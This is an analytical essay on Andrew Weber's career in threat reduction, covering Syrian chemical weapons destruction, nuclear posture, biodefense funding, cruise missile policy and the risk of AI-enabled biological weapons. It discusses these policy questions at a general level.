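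In the autumn of 2010 Weber, Myers and Handelman went to East Africa with Senator Lugar. Weber later told Congress that they had seen anthrax in an ordinary veterinary laboratory with hardly any security. By May 2011 Myers was listing Kenya, Uganda, Pakistan, Afghanistan and India as countries where the agency planned to start or expand biological programs. The programs were meant to gather dangerous pathogens into fewer, safer laboratories and help these countries diagnose outbreaks quickly. The geographical shift that Weber had promised had therefore happened within two years, at least in the agency's plans.

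Mac Thornberry, the Texas Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, questioned what the Pentagon's role in securing pathogens abroad should be, and why it was still paying for work that Russia could now afford. Handelman answered the second question by pointing out that Americans who help cut up a missile launcher can be certain it is gone. This was a good argument while Russia still wanted the help, which it did for about two more years.

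### Syria and Libya

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The US government estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people, and Obama threatened air strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed instead that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, mostly ingredients that its army could mix into nerve agents before use.

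Destroying the chemicals inside a country at war was too dangerous, and no other country would take the worst of them. Albania considered it, and thousands of Albanians protested. The solution was to neutralize those at sea. Danish and Norwegian ships collected the chemicals from the port of Latakia, finishing in June 2014, and in July about 600 tons went aboard an American cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. It carried two Field Deployable Hydrolysis Systems, which break the chemicals down by mixing them with water and other reagents. By 18 August the crew had neutralized 581 tons of a sarin ingredient and about 20 tons of mustard agent, leaving liquid waste for plants in Finland and Germany to treat. Commercial facilities in several countries destroyed most of the rest, and the last of the declared chemicals was gone by January 2016.

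Weber's side of the Pentagon did its most useful work before the agreement. In February 2013, when there was no prospect of Syria handing anything over, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid Army engineers at Edgewood, Maryland, to start building the hydrolysis system. They had a working prototype by the summer. Without it, the diplomats could still have reached a deal in September, but the chemicals might have stayed in Syria for much longer. The engineers deserve most of the credit for the machine, but Weber oversaw the agency that took the risk of funding it.

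When Weber announced his departure in September 2014, he told his staff that he was proud of their successes, beginning with "eliminating chemical weapons programs in Syria and Libya" (Jacobson, 2014, *Weber Leaving as Chief of DoD Nuclear, Chemical, and Bio Defense Programs*). The claim was too strong for Syria, where international inspectors kept finding gaps in the government's declaration. The government amended it repeatedly but never satisfied them. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the inspectors' organization found the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the inspectors said that there might be more than 100 sites connected with the program, far more than Assad had declared.

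The operation was still worth doing. An army with a few hidden tons of sarin ingredients is much less dangerous than one with hundreds of tons, and no later sarin attack killed nearly as many people as the one in Ghouta. But the Americans no longer had the cooperation that made Nunn-Lugar work in Kazakhstan, where the custodians wanted to be rid of the material and led Weber to the storeroom. The inspectors in Syria depended on a list from a government that had just used the weapons and had good reason to keep some back.

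Libya's stockpile was much smaller. Muammar Gaddafi's government had declared about 25 tons of mustard agent in 2004, and after his fall in 2011 the new authorities found mustard-filled shells that he had hidden. With American help, Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in January 2014. About 500 tons of less dangerous ingredients stayed in the country until 2016, so Weber's farewell message was slightly premature about Libya too.

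### The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

A Nuclear Posture Review sets a US administration's nuclear weapons policy. Jacobson counts Weber among the Pentagon team that drafted the Obama administration's review, which came out in April 2010. Weber got one thing he wanted when the review retired the TLAM-N, a nuclear-armed cruise missile that submarines could launch.

The case for keeping the missile was mostly about Japan. A congressional commission under William Perry had warned in 2009 that some Asian allies would be very concerned about losing it, because they saw it as part of the American promise to defend them. The review concluded that bombers and other weapons could do the same job. The Navy had kept the missile in storage since the early 1990s, so retiring it was a fairly small concession.

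The review did not adopt a "sole purpose" policy, which would have declared that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attacks on the United States and its allies. Weber blames Gates, whom he calls "fairly conservative on these issues", and some officials' argument that the nuclear threat might stop Syria from using its chemical weapons against its neighbors. The review stated more generally that in a narrow range of cases nuclear weapons might still deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack. It also included a promise to work towards conditions in which a sole purpose policy would be safe.

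By the summer of 2014 nearly all of the declared Syrian stockpile had left the country, and Gates had left the Pentagon three years earlier. Obama still made no sole purpose declaration before his term ended in 2017, so neither Gates nor Syria can have been the whole obstacle. Weber's other explanation fits better. He told Wiblin and Harris that people who have spent entire careers on nuclear weapons resist any change, and that only a president's direct involvement overcomes this.

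Weber is vaguer about his own part. When Wiblin guessed that Weber had wanted to rule out first strikes, he said that "we fought our battles internally" and that he had supported Obama's vision of reducing nuclear dangers. The review also put off deciding whether to replace the nuclear cruise missile that bombers carry, a weapon he campaigned against after leaving government.

### The biological defense budget

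Weber says that biological defense got roughly $1 billion a year in his time, and that it remained underfunded even though he managed to increase its budget. The budget documents can't confirm the figure, because the Chemical and Biological Defense Program paid for gas masks and chemical detectors as well as vaccines. The request for fiscal year 2011 was $1.578 billion: $370 million to buy equipment, $812 million for advanced development and $396 million for science and technology. It is plausible that $1 billion of that, a little under two thirds, was for biology.

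His claim of an increase needs qualification. The House Armed Services Committee's *Counterproliferation Strategy and the Fiscal Year 2012 National Defense Authorization Budget Request* (2011), a transcript of the March 2011 hearing, records Weber's explanation of why the next request was $52 million lower. He said he had cut some poorly performing programs and made room for two new ones in biological defense. Funding for biological defense could therefore have risen while the total fell, but the transcript gives no separate figure for it.

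One of the new programs was meant to speed up the development and manufacture of medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Weber justified it by citing the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, when the United States took eight months to deliver a vaccine to the public. In a trial run during that pandemic, one of his programs had produced a new antiviral drug within 14 days of getting a sample of the virus, and in ferrets it worked better than Tamiflu, the standard treatment. This showed that a candidate could be designed quickly, but proving that it worked in people and then making millions of doses were slow, which is presumably why the new program focused on those steps.

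In 2021 Weber described the contest as one against the Joint Strike Fighter and the generals who wanted more airplanes, but his opponents gave better reasons at the hearings. Thornberry cited a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found the government's biological defense efforts fragmented. He also thought the Pentagon had taken on too much medical work, some of which belonged to the health agencies. Weber replied that the report was in "a little bit of a time warp", since the health secretary had led a review of medical countermeasures the year before and the administration was now carrying out its recommendations. Handelman had a stronger answer to the objection about medical work. He said troops have to fight in places with diseases they have no protection against, next to allies who may have even less.

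Loretta Sanchez, the California Democrat who chaired the subcommittee in 2010, complained that by February the chemical and biological program had spent less than 2 percent of its 2010 money for equipment or research. General Jess Scarbrough, who was in charge of buying equipment, said that the funds had arrived late and that spending from the 2009 budget was ahead of target. His explanation was reasonable, but appearing slow to spend money weakens a program's case for more.

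Weber also treated nuclear terrorism as a priority. He told Sanchez that the two attacks he feared most were a crude nuclear bomb and a kilogram of anthrax, each used in a city, and he agreed with a congressional commission that the biological attack was more likely. A year later he told the subcommittee's successor that preventing nuclear terrorism was "our number one priority".

He left at the start of October 2014, the last of Obama's original Pentagon nuclear team to go. His deputy, Arthur Hopkins, ran the office without Senate confirmation for the next three years. The Senate confirmed Weber's successor, Guy Roberts, in November 2017.

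## After the Pentagon: Ebola, biological defense and AI

### From Ebola to the Council on Strategic Risks

Weber moved directly from the Pentagon to the State Department in October 2014, when Obama asked him to serve as deputy coordinator for Ebola response. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone since late 2013, and it eventually killed more than 11,000 people. US troops were building treatment centers in Liberia and American health agencies were doing the medical work, so the State Department mostly worked to get other governments to send money, doctors and equipment.

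Weber was the deputy in the department's Ebola unit, which Nancy Powell, a former ambassador to India, led when he arrived. The Hertz Foundation biography credits him with coordinating "U.S. leadership of the international Ebola response" for the department, which makes him sound in charge. It is hard to tell how much of the foreign help resulted from his efforts.

He next became head of global partnerships at Metabiota, a San Francisco company that tracked outbreaks and modeled the risk of epidemics. While he was there, Harvard's Belfer Center made him a non-resident senior fellow to develop a biosecurity project with NTI.

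He had joined the Council on Strategic Risks by early 2019, judging by a profile, *Andrew Charles Weber (born 1960)*, which cites the Council's page about him from 7 February of that year. Alongside his fellowship, he has advised the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Global Governance Forum's *Andy Weber* also lists seats on the boards of the Arms Control Association and Healthcare Ready.

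Ginkgo could gain from policies that Weber urges. The company engineers microbes, but it also has a biosecurity business, which has sequenced samples from travelers at American airports for the US government. In Chartable's *Biosecurity*, a podcast listing, the head of that business calls for a comprehensive global system of monitoring and early detection. Ginkgo's chief executive made a similar case for viral surveillance in a discussion that GZERO Media (2025) published. Weber wants governments to spend billions of dollars a year on much the same kind of monitoring. He was arguing for bigger biological defense budgets at the Pentagon years before Ginkgo entered the field, so the company is unlikely to be the source of his views. Its potential gain is still a reason to check his optimism about sequencing against other evidence.

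### Can defenses make biological weapons obsolete?

The Council's program on biological weapons is called Making Bioweapons Obsolete. Weber explained the idea most fully to Wiblin and Harris in 2021. He argues that a biological weapon is an infectious disease, so a country that can stop any outbreak quickly can also stop an attack, and attackers who know this have less reason to try.

The plan begins with detection. An ordinary test checks for one pathogen that a doctor already suspects, whereas genetic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect a previously unknown pathogen. This matters because the Soviet program had engineered its pathogens, and the Pentagon concluded that it could no longer rely on a list of known ones to prepare. Sequencing costs had fallen 10,000-fold since 2007. Weber imagined people breathing into a tube every morning while they brushed their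 teeth. The device would check for some 300 known pathogens and for unknown ones, then send the results to a public health system that mapped infections like weather.

Home tests on sale today still look for a few named viruses, so this part of the vision is a long way off. Sequencing at hospitals and airports is much more practical, but it leaves gaps. Wiblin asked what would happen if somebody released a disease in a poor country that had none of this equipment. Weber answered that every country needs it, and pointed to the Global Health Security Agenda, an effort launched in 2014 that had grown to more than 70 countries and organizations. (Membership doesn't put a sequencer in a rural clinic.)

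Anthrax is a harder case because it doesn't spread from person to person. By the time sequencing finds it in a patient, everyone the attack will infect has already inhaled it, so early detection can help doctors choose the right drugs but can't prevent further infections. In a September 2023 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Weber said that some non-contagious agents, such as anthrax that resists antibiotics and vaccines, were more probable than contagious ones. The system would therefore help least against one of the attacks he considers more likely.

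Once scientists have the pathogen's sequence, they can use it to design a vaccine. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce one protein from the pathogen, which trains the immune system to recognize it. For a new disease, the manufacturer changes the instructions but uses the same factory. Weber cites Covid-19 as an example. Chinese scientists posted the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. He recalled human trials starting "a little over a month later", though they began nine weeks later. He said that in future a country could have a vaccine or treatment in "a month at the most."

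Moderna was so quick partly because scientists already knew, from years of work on related coronaviruses, which protein to target. They might not know this for an unfamiliar pathogen. Scientists sequenced HIV in 1985 and still have no vaccine for it. An attacker can also choose the pathogen, and would presumably avoid those that are easy to vaccinate against.

Most of the time between the sequencing of the Covid virus and the first vaccine injections in 2020 went on testing. Weber put the delay at ten months and said it happened because no mRNA vaccine had been through full human trials. He suggested replacing some human testing with laboratory models of human organs, and having American, British and European regulators accept each other's emergency approvals. In one encouraging case since then, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for boosters against new Covid variants in June 2022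 and authorized them two months later without waiting for human trials of that exact version. But hundreds of millions of people had already taken the original vaccine. Regulators facing a new disease would know much less about the dose and the side effects, and a mistake in a vaccine for a whole country could hurt many people. A month looks too optimistic for a vaccine against anything but a close relative of a known virus.

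Weber described an unnamed company that was building a machine the size of a glove box to produce millions of vaccine doses in days. His better evidence for fast production was Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's Covid vaccine program, which paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. He wanted factories to stay "warm" between emergencies by making ordinary products, and he liked Wiblin's idea of vaccines against the common cold. Well over a hundred different viruses cause colds, and nobody sells a common cold vaccine. Without a commercial product, the government has to pay for spare capacity, but in August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

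Weber suggested vaccine patches that could be mailed to people, and vaccines that don't need freezers. These would make delivery much easier, but they wouldn't help with people who refuse to be vaccinated. Roughly three in ten Americans never completed a first course of Covid vaccine. In the 2023 session Weber also said masks and protective suits would be the best defense until a vaccine was ready, and that the country needed better and cheaper ones. They deserve a bigger place in the plan than he gave them in 2021, because they work even against a pathogen nobody has identified.

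### Attackers who don't expect to be stopped, or don't care

Weber calls the last part of his argument deterrence by denial, which means persuading attackers that they will fail rather than threatening to punish them. His colleagues disagreed about it at an August 2019 workshop on making biological weapons obsolete, held by the Council and Sandia National Laboratories. *A Summary of Workshop Discussions* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2020) reports that some participants thought a plausible defense might be enough to deter an attack. Others replied that attackers may not be fully logical, or may act out of desperation whether or not the weapon would cause mass casualties.

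A state might also aim for less than mass casualties. Singh and colleagues describe attacks that are too small to provoke a response, and others that look like natural outbreaks. A good vaccine program reduces the damage from such attacks, but an attacker who mainly wants disruption and expects never to be caught may still think one worth trying. Weber gives North Korea as an example of a likely user, and fears it could use secret agents to release a disease anywhere it has diplomats.

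This makes it important to find out who carried out an attack. The 2019 participants disagreed about that too, and some argued that a fast response would make attribution unnecessary. That seems wrong for a covert attack, because exposure may be the only thing the government behind it fears. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study with a similar aim to Weber's, has a separate chapter on attribution, alongside detection and response.

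"Obsolete" is therefore too strong a word. But the defenses would be worth building even if they deterred nobody, because they would also work against natural epidemics. Weber makes this point himself, and it is the best part of his case.

### The bill

In 2021 Weber estimated that spending about $20 billion a year through the Pentagon and the health department could solve the problem in about a decade. He called this a pittance beside a defense budget of $750 billion. He also wanted the Pentagon's own spending on biological defense, which had been about $1 billion a year when he worked there, to rise at least tenfold. He gave no breakdown of the $20 billion, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a costed plan.

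The Biden administration came close to asking for that much in 2022, when it proposed $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biological defense, or nearly $18 billion a year. Congress didn't approve it. Pentagon funding for chemical and biological defense has changed little. Weber said in September 2023 that it was less than a fifth of one percent of the department's budget, which works out to no more than about $1.6 billion. The program had requested almost exactly that amount for 2011, not adjusted for inflation.

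*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House biological security team had as many as 30 members at the end of Biden's term, and that cuts early in Trump's second term depleted it. The White House has since started hiring again, and by August 2026 the administration was trying to strengthen its defenses. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged it to restore that capacity and update the national strategies. Weber's plan was for everyone, but the Army also has its own, which could protect soldiers. The Army aims to be able to fight and win in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026).

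### The case against nuclear-armed cruise missiles

Since leaving government, Weber has also campaigned against nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In October 2015 he and William Perry, who had announced Project Sapphire as defense secretary, published *Mr. President, kill the new cruise missile* in the Washington Post. The article opposed the Long-Range Standoff weapon, a replacement for the cruise missile that American bombers carry. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review had put off a decision on the replacement.

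Their main objection was that cruise missiles come with either conventional or nuclear warheads, and a country under attack can't tell which kind is on the way. Cruise missiles also fly low and quietly, giving little warning, whereas satellites detect the large flash of heat when a ballistic missile launches. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that American planners worried most about a Russian submarine off the coast firing cruise missiles at Washington and destroying the government. He said Moscow has the same fear about American missiles.

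The United States and Russia have both fired large numbers of conventional cruise missiles without setting off a nuclear war. That is weak evidence against Weber's argument, because the targets were in countries such as Iraq and Ukraine that had no nuclear weapons. A better test came in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but an adviser to its prime minister said afterwards that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for one base was nuclear.

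A large nuclear power can wait until a missile lands to see what it does without losing much of its ability to retaliate. A few cruise missiles cannot destroy Russia's submarines and mobile launchers, for example. Weber's argument is much stronger for a strike on a capital, because the missile may kill the people who would order the retaliation.

Supporters of these missiles say that they make deterrence more believable. If Russia used one small nuclear weapon in Europe, an all-out American response would lead to the destruction of the United States, and Moscow might bet that no president would order it. A president who had smaller weapons could respond on the same scale. Weber calls this "twisted logic." In his view, having small weapons makes leaders more willing to use them, and a limited nuclear war could become a full one within minutes. He thinks that Moscow will be deterred if it merely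 suspects that the United States might respond with its big missiles. In 2023 he asked whether Putin should think that a "small" nuclear weapon would meet with a proportionate response.

Nobody knows whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited, since two nuclear powers have never fought one. But the argument about limited options doesn't settle whether to build the new cruise missile, because the United States already has low-yield warheads on submarine-launched ballistic missiles and low-yield bombs for aircraft. The new missile would mainly let bombers attack without flying through air defenses, which is a real military advantage but a narrower one than preserving deterrence. Canceling it would still leave the other small nuclear weapons Weber objects to.

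Weber supports other nuclear forces, including the new B-21 bomber, missile submarines and a somewhat cheaper force of land-based missiles, and he wants more money for secure command systems. He would like a ban on nuclear cruise missiles that covers every nuclear-armed country. This would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, the same problem a defender faces. The 1987 treaty that Weber cites as a model avoided this by banning both kinds of ground-launched missile, but neither Washington nor Moscow is likely to give up the conventional missiles on its ships.

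Political decisions have gone against Weber. He told Wiblin and Harris that Biden would probably adopt the sole purpose policy, which Obama never did, and should cancel the bomber missile immediately. Biden did neither. In his 2022 review, Biden cancelled a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile that the first Trump administration had started, but Congress kept funding it and in late 2023 ordered the Navy to have it in service by 2034. Congress added about $2 billion more in July 2025. Both missiles were still in development at the start of 2026, and the Air Force planned to begin producing the bomber missile in 2027.

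### AI and biological weapons

In the 2021 interview, Weber mentioned AI only as something that could speed up drug discovery. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the statement went on to compare the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center lists Weber among the signers. The statement does not mention biological weapons, so his signature doesn't show how he thought AI would affect them.

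In the online session that September, he wrote that AI was expanding access to "recipes", as the internet had, and would give capability to terrorists who had so far either been caught or been "not very capable". He also worried that sophisticated actors would use it to engineer enhanced pathogens. Someone asked how likely it was that AI would be involved if a human-caused biological catastrophe killed more than 1% of humanity within 15 years. He gave no number, but said he "would not be at all surprised" by a catastrophe that AI had enabled.

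In the same session he praised "responsible AI companies" for working on safeguards, and said that he didn't know enough to answer a question about a kill switch. Within a year he was backing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required one for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to test whether their models could cause critical harm. In a press release of 21 August 2024, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, names Weber as a supporter. OpenAI had argued that Congress should handle the matter. The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office.

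These statements all date from when AI models were much weaker than they are now. The newer evidence supports Weber's view on access to knowledge. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when a leading AI model helped them. The improvement came over successive models, within months.

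Having a plan for a biological weapon is still far from having the weapon. In August 2026 Stanford researchers reported that they had used AI to create new viruses from scratch that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) notes that this kind of work still takes a huge amount of manual labor in the laboratory, which is a barrier to anyone who wants a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, but it killed nobody. How much AI would help such groups depends on what they lacked. AI models can now supply much of the written knowledge but help less with laboratory skill, though a former official told Axios that AI also gives people with limited experience a better chance of getting experiments to work.

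In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that the whole discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios are distorting policy. They have a point about planning around whatever is merely possible. But their criticism of nightmare scenarios doesn't apply to the trials with AI models, which measured a change in what ordinary people can do, at least on paper.

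States already have the laboratories, so for them the question is whether they would want such a weapon. Contagious weapons are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own side. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that AI might one day remove this drawback by helping states design more controllable weapons, though it called the idea speculative and saw serious technical obstacles. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that developing biological weapons was "madness" for a country that has nuclear ones. Yet in 2023 he said that every country with chemical or biological weapons also had nuclear weapons, except Syria, which had leftover chemical weapons. If he is right about that, the lack of a good reason to have these weapons does little to stop states from having them.

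Some former officials, like Weber, have moved from praising AI companies' voluntary safeguards to wanting rules. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action, set before a crisis. Weber's defensive plan would need less revision, because he designed it for a pathogen nobody had seen before. It would work the same way whether a Soviet-style institute or an AI model had helped create the pathogen.
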